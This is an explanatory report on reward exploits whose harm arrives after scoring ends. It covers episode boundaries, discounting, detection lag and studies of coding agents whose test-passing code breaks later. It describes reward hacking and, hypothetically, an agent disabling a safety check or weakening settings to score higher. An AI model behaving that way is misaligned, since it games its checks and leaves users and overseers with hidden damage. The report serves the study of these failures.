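# Delayed consequences and the detection of reward exploits

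## What is an episode, and which consequences fall outside it?

A reward exploit, which the AI literature mostly calls reward hacking, is behaviour that scores high on the rewarded measure but fails the purpose the measure stands for. Many exploits are obvious to anyone who looks at what the system is doing. Others do their harm after the behaviour has been scored. For example, a program passes its tests and breaks months later, or a trading strategy earns steadily until it collapses. An exploit's detection lag is the time from its first use until someone recognises it as an exploit, and it depends a good deal on when scoring stops.

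The vocabulary for talking about this comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a computer program by trial and error. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a loop between an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward, or return, which in the simplest case is a plain sum over the n steps of a run:

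G = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … + Rₙ

The result then depends on what the reward measures. Designers can rarely measure the outcome they want, so they instead reward a quantity they can count, called the proxy reward.

### A boat race scored by targets

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI described what became the standard example. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which most players understand the aim to be finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race anyway, and they put the game into an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three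 targets, timing its laps so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

A viewer who knows nothing about machine learning can tell within a single run whether the boat is racing or going round in circles. The score was a bad summary of the run, but everything that went wrong happened during the run, and no damage outlasted it. OpenAI could suggest that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling because a person rating the run would have seen all the evidence on the screen.

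### Where an episode ends

An episode is a single run of a task, with a score that becomes final when the run ends. In Sutton and Barto's account, the environment then resets to a starting state, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. They note that this makes the mathematics easier, because each action affects only the finite number of rewards that follow it within the episode. The designer has arranged for the rewards to stop there, but an action's effects on the world may continue after the episode ends. In Sutton and Barto's notation, the end of an episode is entry into a state that the agent never leaves and that yields a reward of zero at every step, so nothing that happens afterwards changes the score.

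Episodes vary greatly in length. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) surveyed robotics and simulation tasks in which the environment typically resets every 100 to 1,000 steps, or after a few seconds or a few minutes. When developers train a chatbot on human preferences, the episode usually ends after one response (*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). Episodes are longer for agents, models that act over many steps with tools. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and typically receives no reward until the last step, when unit tests or another automatic check return a 1 or a 0.

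### Three ways for an effect to escape the score

An off-episode consequence is an effect of an agent's action that does not enter the episode's score because it occurs after the episode ends, the episode's record omits it, or a reset erases it. These three cases call for different checks.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear example of a consequence that falls outside the episode because it comes too late. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit, and each step there gives a reward of −1. Since the episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to wait and jump at the last step, for a return of 1. If the episode ran ten steps longer, the same jump would return 1 − 10 = −9.

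Pardo and colleagues saw a physical version of this in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. When they gave the agent the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop efficiently and then, as time ran out, to throw itself forward in what they call a "photo finish". If the simulation ran longer, the robot would fall over. The dive is good technique if the goal is to win a 300-step race, but it is an exploit if the robot is meant to keep moving, because the fall comes just after reward stops being counted. Pardo and colleagues could also eliminate the dive by having their training method count, at each time limit, an estimate of the reward still to come. An agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

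Other effects happen during the run but go uncounted because the score omits them. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase on the way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives a similar example in which a homeowner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. The owner prefers a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2, to a clean attic, worth 1, while the proxy scores them 0 and 1. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. They prove that, when all policies are considered, including those that act partly at random, a proxy avoids being hackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if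 one of the two rewards values all policies equally. A score that leaves something out is therefore rarely guaranteed to be safe, although the definition doesn't tell anyone how likely training is to find the bad policy.

Language-model agents now cause side effects like the broken vase in office tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a case in which the paper's automatic checker may mark a task complete although the agent has sent a message to outsiders without knowing which email the user meant. To catch such side effects across 201 tasks, the benchmark's designers had to specify which objects the agent may edit, which fields may change and whether it may notify anyone, as well as the desired end state. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) takes coding tasks that already have correctness tests and adds a test for harm, which runs on the final state of the sandbox. It looks for lasting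 damage such as deleted files or widened permissions, which can easily go unnoticed when the task appears to have succeeded. The test cannot detect that an agent widened a permission and later restored it, because the final state holds no trace of the change, and each task checks for only one designated harm.

With resets, the effect does take place, and then the training system removes it. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe for an open language model in which every coding run gets its own virtual machine, restored from a snapshot in seconds. The task's tests run inside that machine, and the system destroys it when the run ends. This keeps code written by the model away from other machines and lets each attempt start from a fully prepared environment. It also means that if an agent leaves behind a runaway process or a weakened setting that the tests do not look for, no later run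 is affected. The habit does carry over, because training strengthens whatever the agent did on the way to a passing score. If the same model later leaves similar damage on a company's live server, there may be no snapshot to restore.

Robotics researchers have studied resets the longest, mainly because resetting a physical robot takes labour. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an arm that pushes an object out of its reach and cannot retrieve it. In ordinary training, a person or a script returns the object, so the mistake affects only one episode. When Sharma and colleagues made resets rare, both standard methods and methods designed for infrequent resets struggled, and the agents often got stuck. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) makes irreversibility the experimental variable in eight simulated manipulation domains and reports that the performance of agents trained without resets collapses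 as the environment becomes less recoverable. Both works show that regular resets had hidden the difficulty of learning when mistakes persist, but they bear on the question only indirectly because they measure how well agents do their tasks, not how often they exploit a reward.

### Discounting inside the episode

Even before the episode ends, a late effect may hardly count. Most textbook reinforcement learning multiplies each reward by a discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, once for every step of delay:

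G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Sutton and Barto introduce the discount factor because an undiscounted sum could be infinite in a task that never ends. Discounting also gives the near future much more weight than the distant future. With γ = 0.99, an effect 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight, and an effect 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of it. A loss 1,000 steps away would have to be some 23,000 times as large as an immediate gain to cancel it. Discounting depends on the number of steps, not the hours elapsed, and a fast simulation may run 1,000 steps within minutes.

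Discounting probably matters less for today's language-model agents. In the common group-relative methods that He and colleagues describe, the training program samples several runs from the same starting point and compares their returns. It then gives every step of a run, from first to last, the same credit or blame, based on how far the run's return was above or below the group average. Such training misses late effects mostly because the episode ends before they occur.

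### Two meanings of "episode"

So far, "episode" has meant whatever unit the designers chose to score. That definition doesn't specify how long after an action its consequences can still affect training. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit at the end of which the designers give reward, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. It extends only as far as consequences that influence later adjustments to the model. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode could not exceed six months, because nothing after 1 July could have influenced an adjustment, and it could easily be much shorter.

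Carlsmith illustrates this with a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. Training might produce a model whose goal is to get coins within the ten minutes, or one whose goal is to get coins over all time, since both goals can earn the same reward. Training adjusts the model only in response to what happens in those ten minutes, so it never directly pushes the model to care about later consequences, though the model might come to care about them in some other way.

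The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode often coincide, but designers cannot assume that they do. Carlsmith notes that language models learn to allocate effort in ways that help with later words as well as the next one, so treating each predicted word as an episode would misjudge how far ahead the training incentives extend. Some algorithms even teach simple agents to trade reward in one episode for reward in another. He recommends examining the training process closely and running experiments, and concedes that the incentivized episode is harder to measure than the intuitive one.

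A harder case is a supervisor who is good at forecasting, and who can predict an action's effects and reward it accordingly before any of them occur. Carlsmith leaves such predictions out of his definition, while granting that they can train a model to optimise over long horizons using short episodes. The distinction matters because errors in the forecast carry over into the reward.

### Late harm without any aim

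Carlsmith mainly worries about a model that has goals extending beyond the episode and plans to gain power to pursue them, but a model can cause late harm without either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the others. A robot rewarded only for moving a box, for example, may knock over a vase in its path without having any goal of breaking it. Training may even favour the harmful act. Suppose a coding agent can finish sooner by switching off a slow safety check that would first be needed in six months. The shortcut raises the score today, so training reinforces it, and the failure six months later has no effect on training.

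Keeping agents short-sighted does not solve this. A short episode removes a reason to aim at late effects, but the agent can still cause them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that do not see the effects of their actions on future data, such as a recommender that drives some of its users away. They point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, so the behaviour may still occur incidentally.

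Designers can penalise a harm they anticipate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot knocking over a vase. Penalising every change to the environment is not a good alternative, because an agent trained that way would also resist changes made by nature and other people.

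## Why does a delay make an exploit harder to notice?

If harm never enters an agent's score, training cannot correct it. Someone has to notice the harm and work back to the behaviour that caused it. The detection lag is then the sum of three waits:

detection lag = time until harm occurs + time until someone observes it + time until someone traces it to the exploit

Suppose the coding agent switches off a slow safety check that nobody will need for six months. When the check is needed, its absence lets corrupted records into a database. A customer complains three weeks later, and engineers spend two more weeks tracing the problem to the agent's change. They find the change a little over seven months after the agent made it, and for the first six of those months it had caused no problems for anyone to report.

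The time until harm occurs depends mostly on what triggers it, and better monitoring of outcomes does not shorten it. The harm takes longer to observe when it falls on people who never rate the system, or when nobody measures the relevant outcome more than once a year. Tracing the harm back to the action takes longer when many other events lie between them. It is also harder when the evidence is gone, which may be the case if the training system destroyed the agent's sandbox at the end of the run.

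A reviewer who reads the agent's changes carefully on the first day may notice the disabled check and understand what it will lead to before any harm occurs. But that reviewer has to predict the harm, whereas someone watching the boat race could see the problem on the screen.

Factories have the same problem with defective parts. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, studied a division of a US carmaker that made electronic components. Its plants kept large stocks of half-finished parts between machines so that a breakdown at one machine would not idle the next. The stocks also delayed the discovery of faults, because a machine could make many defective parts before workers further down the line found the first one. Between 1988 and 1995, the division cut its average manufacturing time from about fifteen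 days to less than one. This reduced the output that could be spoiled by a fault detectable only at the last operation from about fifteen days' worth to less than a day's.

### Reward continues during the wait

A model in training may use an exploit more often the longer it goes unnoticed, because every high score makes the behaviour that earned it more likely.

Suppose a hypothetical system trains on 10,000 episodes a day. If its developers recognise an exploit after one day, training has rewarded it up to 10,000 times. If they take 90 days, training has rewarded it up to 900,000 times. These are upper limits, because a new exploit usually appears in only a few episodes. Suppose it starts in one episode in 1,000 and its odds double with each week of training. After a week it appears in about 0.2 percent of episodes, which a spot check could easily miss. After thirteen weeks its odds have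 grown 8,192-fold, and it appears in about 89 percent of episodes.

A common exploit is probably easy to find if its harm is immediate. If the harm comes later, the exploit's spread leaves investigators with few runs that don't use it. They can no longer easily compare the later results of agents that used the shortcut with those of agents that did not, and by then the shortcut may look like the normal way to do the task.

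### Other causes and ordinary variation

During a long wait, other things happen that could also explain the result. In the six months before the missing safety check matters, other engineers will have edited the same program and its traffic may have doubled. A person who took bad financial advice may meanwhile have changed jobs.

The number of possible explanations for a result can grow very quickly as the delay gets longer. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* uses computer simulations of organisations whose present results depend on their earlier actions, and reports that the complexity of learning grows exponentially with the length of the delay. For example, if a manager chooses between two options every month and the result depends on the last three choices, there are 2³ = 8 histories to tell apart, but if it depends on the last twelve, there are 4,096.

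Developers can deal with much of this by experiment. If they assign users at random to two versions of a system, then job changes and market swings affect both groups alike on average. What remains is ordinary variation between people, and the experiment has to be large enough for the effect to stand out from it. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 16/d²

Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The matching points on the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7, which rounds to 16.

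Because the rule squares d, an effect one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many people. Each group needs 1,600 people when d = 0.1 and 160,000 when d = 0.01. Detecting rare, very large losses, like those in finance, can require even longer records.

A small average effect can hide a larger harm to a few users. Suppose an exploit harms 2 percent of users by half a standard deviation each. If analysts could identify the affected users and similar users of a version without the exploit, they would need only 16/0.5² = 64 people in each group to detect the harm. Otherwise they have to compare all users, which reduces the average effect to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and raises the number needed to 16/0.01² = 160,000 per group. A delay makes this more likely, because records of who received which answer tend to disappear over time.

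Delay can also shrink d directly. Suppose an agent's action causes a single loss equal to one standard deviation of a firm's daily profit. If analysts compare profits on the right day, d is 1 and they need 16 firms in each group. If they can only compare totals over 100 days, and the days vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √100 = 10 times as large, so d falls to 0.1 and they need 1,600 firms in each group. Daily records would help only if the analysts knew which day to look at.

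### The system has moved on

Developers also replace their systems while they wait. If the developers in the earlier example retrain their model once a month, they will have trained three newer models by day 90, and the evidence that arrives that day will be about the model that first used the exploit, which they no longer run.

Replacing the model sometimes removes the problem. But if the developers used the same proxy reward each time, or trained later models on the first model's output, the exploit may well have survived. To find out, they need a saved copy of the old model, its logs and a test that reproduces the harm. Without these, they can easily assume that an update has already fixed the fault.

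Releasing new versions also makes it harder to tell which one caused a bad outcome, because a customer who has used the product for three months has dealt with several. If the outcome takes six months to appear and a new version comes out every month, the newest version with a complete record is always about six versions old. This is a large part of why people use surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for an outcome that takes too long to appear.

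### Long tasks bring less feedback

Extending the episode to include the harm means the harm can lower the score, but long episodes make feedback scarce.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 machines, each handling one run at a time. If a run takes an hour, the machines finish 24,000 runs a day. If it takes a week, they finish about 143. To detect an effect of d = 0.1 on some result of the runs, the developer needs two groups of 1,600 runs, which take a little over three hours if the runs are short and 22 days if they are long. For d = 0.01, the times are 13 days and about six years. One compensation is that training with longer runs also has fewer chances to reward an exploit in the same number of days.

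Each long run is also harder to understand. If an agent takes 2,000 steps and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, one run takes nearly 17 hours to read. It is similarly difficult during training to work out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose the agent disables a check at step 40, something breaks at step 1,900 and the run scores zero. Methods that blame every step equally will discourage the other 1,999 steps as well. Singling out step 40 requires comparing many runs, some with the check disabled and some without, and long tasks leave fewer runs to compare.

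Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined a task's "effective horizon length" in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* as the amount of experience needed in training, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. It is short if useful feedback follows every word, and long if the only signal is a noisy judgment at the end of a project. A long task can therefore have a short effective horizon if good feedback arrives along the way. In Cotra's estimates, the computing power needed for training rises in proportion to the effective horizon length.

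Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Coding and mathematics have gained most from it because a computer can check the answers. Developers who want to train models on slower work therefore have a strong reason to reward something they can check immediately, which allows exploits whose consequences appear only later.

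Meanwhile, the tasks are getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

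*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's own explanation, states that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. An agent may finish a human week's work much faster. The arithmetic above depends on the agent's running time and number of steps, which the horizon indicates only loosely.

The horizons are uncertain too, partly because evaluators, like trainers, have little good data on long tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR's collection had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the long ones were more often guesses. The growth in horizons is much better established than their current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time changed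 by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

### How people learn from late results

The people who oversee an AI system also learn from results, and they can learn the wrong lesson when results arrive late. Repenning and Sterman's carmaker is an example. They interviewed 56 people, in 64 interviews, about two improvement programmes led by the same executive. One succeeded in shortening manufacturing time, while the other, meant to speed up product development, failed to meet most of its objectives.

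From these interviews, company records and observation of the work, Repenning and Sterman developed the idea of a "capability trap", in which staff under pressure to meet a target spend more hours on production and fewer on maintenance and learning. Output rises at once, but later the neglected process deteriorates and output falls. The staff respond by cutting maintenance again. Managers see that pressure worked, and when performance slips they often wrongly conclude that the workers have become lazy and need more pressure.

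In this report's terms, output is the proxy reward and skipped maintenance is the exploit. The managers have every figure they asked for, but the early figures support the wrong explanation and the later ones seem to confirm it. The study covers one division of one company, and the researchers deliberately chose a striking success and a striking failure, so it shows how managers can be misled this way but not how often it happens.

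Laboratory experiments can vary the delay while holding the rest of the task fixed, and an early one found no effect. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had MIT students manage a simulated inventory for 30 rounds at a time. Their production decisions also changed sales, either immediately or after two or four rounds. Nine students completed all thirteen versions of the task. On average, the lowest achievable cost was 56 percent of the cost they ran up. They tended to do worse when production had a stronger influence on sales, but the length of the delay made no detectable difference.

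With nine participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Diehl had also told the students how long the delay was and how strongly production affected sales. Someone overseeing a model with an undiscovered exploit doesn't know either of these things, or even that there is a delayed effect to look for. Later evidence mostly points the other way. For example, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) reported that delay worsened performance.

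The two experiments in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) come closest to a choice between a sound method and an exploit. Members of the general public and experienced managers ran a simulated service firm in which several strategies could work. Longer delays pushed both groups towards strategies that paid off quickly, even when those strategies were worse. Delay and uncertainty could also lead people to stick with their initial beliefs. The managers were more confident in theirs, and they did worse than the public when the simulated firm did not work as they expected.

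## Does code that passes its tests cause trouble later?

Developers often reward coding agents by running tests on the code they write, so coding is a natural place to look for delayed harm. The standard setup comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model sees the unfixed code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the program. The evaluators apply the patch and run two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should keep passing. The patch counts as a success if every test passes.

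A patch can pass its tests and still create extra work later, which programmers call technical debt. The code may be hard to build on because it repeats itself or tangles together parts of the program that used to be separate. The patch may also break behaviour that none of the tests check. Someone with the right test could find broken behaviour the day the agent makes the change, but awkward structure causes no trouble until someone needs to change the code.

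### Running each task from two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate these effects. The benchmark, SWE-Maintain, is built from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each of its 100 episodes is a sequence of three changes that the projects' developers made, such as a bug fix followed by a new feature. For each change, the agent gets a short instruction, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeds.

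Pan and colleagues ran the second and third tasks of each episode twice. One run started from the code that the developers had written for the preceding tasks, as SWE-bench does, and the other started from the code that the agent had left. The agent, instruction and tests were the same in both runs, so the difference in success measures the effect of building on the agent's own code instead of the developers'. Pan and colleagues also replayed the developers' changes in order and kept only episodes in which the earlier tests kept passing, apart from a few tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. If an earlier test fails during an agent's episode, the agent's code therefore caused the failure.

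The study tested five coding systems, each with two models, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own work (95 percent interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Chance differences between runs don't explain the gap, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the runs that went on to build on the agent's own work did 1.8 points better.

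A stricter score counts a task as done only if all the tests from earlier tasks pass too. By that standard the gap was 14.0 points. Pan and colleagues then split the pairs according to the state of the code that the agent had inherited from itself:

| Later tasks | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
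| Inherited code fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Inherited code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Same, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. The last row leaves out 10 pairs in which the agent's earlier changes had already completed the next task, and 18 that Pan and colleagues could not check for this. The interval in that row excludes an average disadvantage of more than half a point.

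Where the inherited code failed an earlier test, part of the gap follows from the definition, since the old failure counts against the new task unless the agent repairs it, and agents almost never did. Their success rate on the new tasks themselves was also 7.6 points lower. In one episode, an agent wrote a helper function to read text, but the function split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so it failed the tests. When the next task was to make another part of the program accept text, the agent reused the faulty method and failed again. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

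### Most of the late cost was visible at once

Much of this inherited damage came from code that had never passed its tests. This was true of all the damage inherited at the second task, because the only earlier tests are those of the first task. In 28 percent of cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. An agent in training would have received no reward for such work, so it isn't a reward exploit.

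Changes that pass their own tests but break something else are closer to a reward exploit, because a reward based only on the new tests would give them full credit. They appeared in the runs that started from the developers' code, where every earlier test passes at the start. Averaged over the ten combinations, agents in those runs passed the new task's tests about 46 percent of the time but met the stricter standard only about 34 percent of the time. Roughly a quarter of the changes that passed their own tests had therefore broken behaviour that an earlier test covered.

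In both cases the fault was there as soon as the agent finished, and running the earlier tests would have revealed it. Most of the later problems in this study could have been detected without waiting by using a wider set of tests. The agents could not run the earlier tests because Pan and colleagues had hidden them, but a real project can keep its old tests and run them after every change. A developer training an agent can also include them in the reward.

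In one episode, an agent's code failed in a way that the earlier tests could not have caught. The agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has the function "xrange". The developers had defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. New code from the project's later history then relied on the file-wide definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version, in code unrelated to the third task. The replay may exaggerate this kind of failure, because the developers wrote the new code for their own version of the file. Someone adding it to the agent's version would probably have hit the error straight away.

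The evidence that passing code does no harm comes from short episodes and small programs. Each episode has three tasks, the median project has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines. Awkward structure may take longer to cause trouble, and may matter more in a large program. The tests also leave some behaviour unchecked, so code in the passing group could still contain faults that no later task touched.

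The same agent also always continued the code, and a person might struggle with code that an agent finds easy to continue. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could continue such work, in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the others one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. They found no significant difference between programs written with and without AI in how long the second group took or in the quality of the code it wrote. But the experiment took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions in a chat window, so it provides little evidence about code that an agent writes largely on its own.

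### Building on a growing mess

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more room to make bad design decisions. The benchmark, first released in March 2026, has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. The agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own program at every step. The instructions specify what the program must do, but the agent chooses its internal structure. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then three more languages. An agent that designs its first version only for Python will have to rewrite a lot of it.

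Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), a count of the independent routes through a function, which rises with every branch. Each function f gets a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 200/400 = 0.5. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

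Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one run, the main function written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. The verbosity comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because Orlanski and colleagues wrote the 137 verbosity patterns with agents' habits in mind.

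Asking GPT-5.5 for better code, with instructions to avoid such habits, lowered its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. The instructions generally improved the first version of the code but did not stop its later decline.

That 14.8 percent was the highest score among the 15 models, and no model completed a whole problem. Without the tests from earlier steps, GPT-5.5's score rises to 28.1 percent. So at nearly half of the steps where it met the new requirements, its program failed a test from an earlier step. This fits the results of SWE-Maintain, where old failures also stayed in the code and lowered later scores.

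In both studies, messy structure was also a poor predictor of whether an agent would succeed at the next step. In SlopCodeBench, the correlation between erosion and the next step's pass rate was practically zero (−0.018). Pan and colleagues found that none of six properties of an agent's earlier changes, including their size and complexity, reliably predicted failure on the next task. They had only 36 such failures, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

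The studies differ on effort. The average cost of a step in SlopCodeBench rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last. In SWE-Maintain, on tasks that agents solved from both starting points, building on their own code took only about 3 percent more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), a difference within the range of chance. But SlopCodeBench did not run the same steps from clean code, and its programs grew with each step. Program length predicted the cost of the next step much better than erosion did, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.17, so some of the extra cost probably comes from working on a bigger program. Measuring how much the messy code adds would require longer sequences with a clean-code comparison.

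### Maintainers' objections and projects' records

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reject much of the code that passes its tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the AI approval rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34 percent counts as 50 percent. After this adjustment, the approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

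Some of these patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught these failures immediately. Other objections concerned code quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Those objections are partly predictions that the code will be a burden later, and METR did not follow the patches to see whether the predictions came true. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, unlike human contributors, who normally revise theirs. The newest model dates from autumn 2025.

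*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 open-source projects after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it. Most of the adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025. Developers using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30 percent on average and code complexity by 42 percent, and both stayed high. A team that judged Cursor on its first two months would have measured the full gain in speed but missed how long the added complexity lasted.

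Part of this comes from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for codebase growth, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9 percent. Technical debt does not fully explain the lost speed. In their model, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from using Cursor, and they think many developers probably tried the tool and stopped using it.

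Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, come closer to measuring a detection lag. They looked for later changes that repaired a specific earlier one within 30 days. Developers or agents repaired 3.68 percent of 2,012 accepted agent changes and 2.34 percent of 4,063 human ones. Within the same project, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a human's (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the repairs came in the first week. Many faults evidently surface quickly, but the study cannot show how many take longer than 30 days.

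Studies that follow code for longer disagree, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure. They tracked 854,139 lines in 215 projects for at least five months. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed code from Devin, an agent that works largely without supervision, sooner than human code. Only 3 did after accounting for single edits that change many lines in the same project. Code from supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. An earlier study by Xia and Miller found that agent code lasts about as long as human code but needs 1.49 times as many corrective changes. Rahman and colleagues found that this result depends on how researchers identify corrective changes.

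Some results favour the agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 changes and reports that projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by humans. Low rates of repair and removal are only weak evidence of quality, though, because people also leave code unchanged when they haven't noticed its faults.

### Security flaws in working code

Security flaws are harder to detect because the program works normally for everyone except an attacker. Old tests keep passing, and the next developer or agent can build on the code without trouble.

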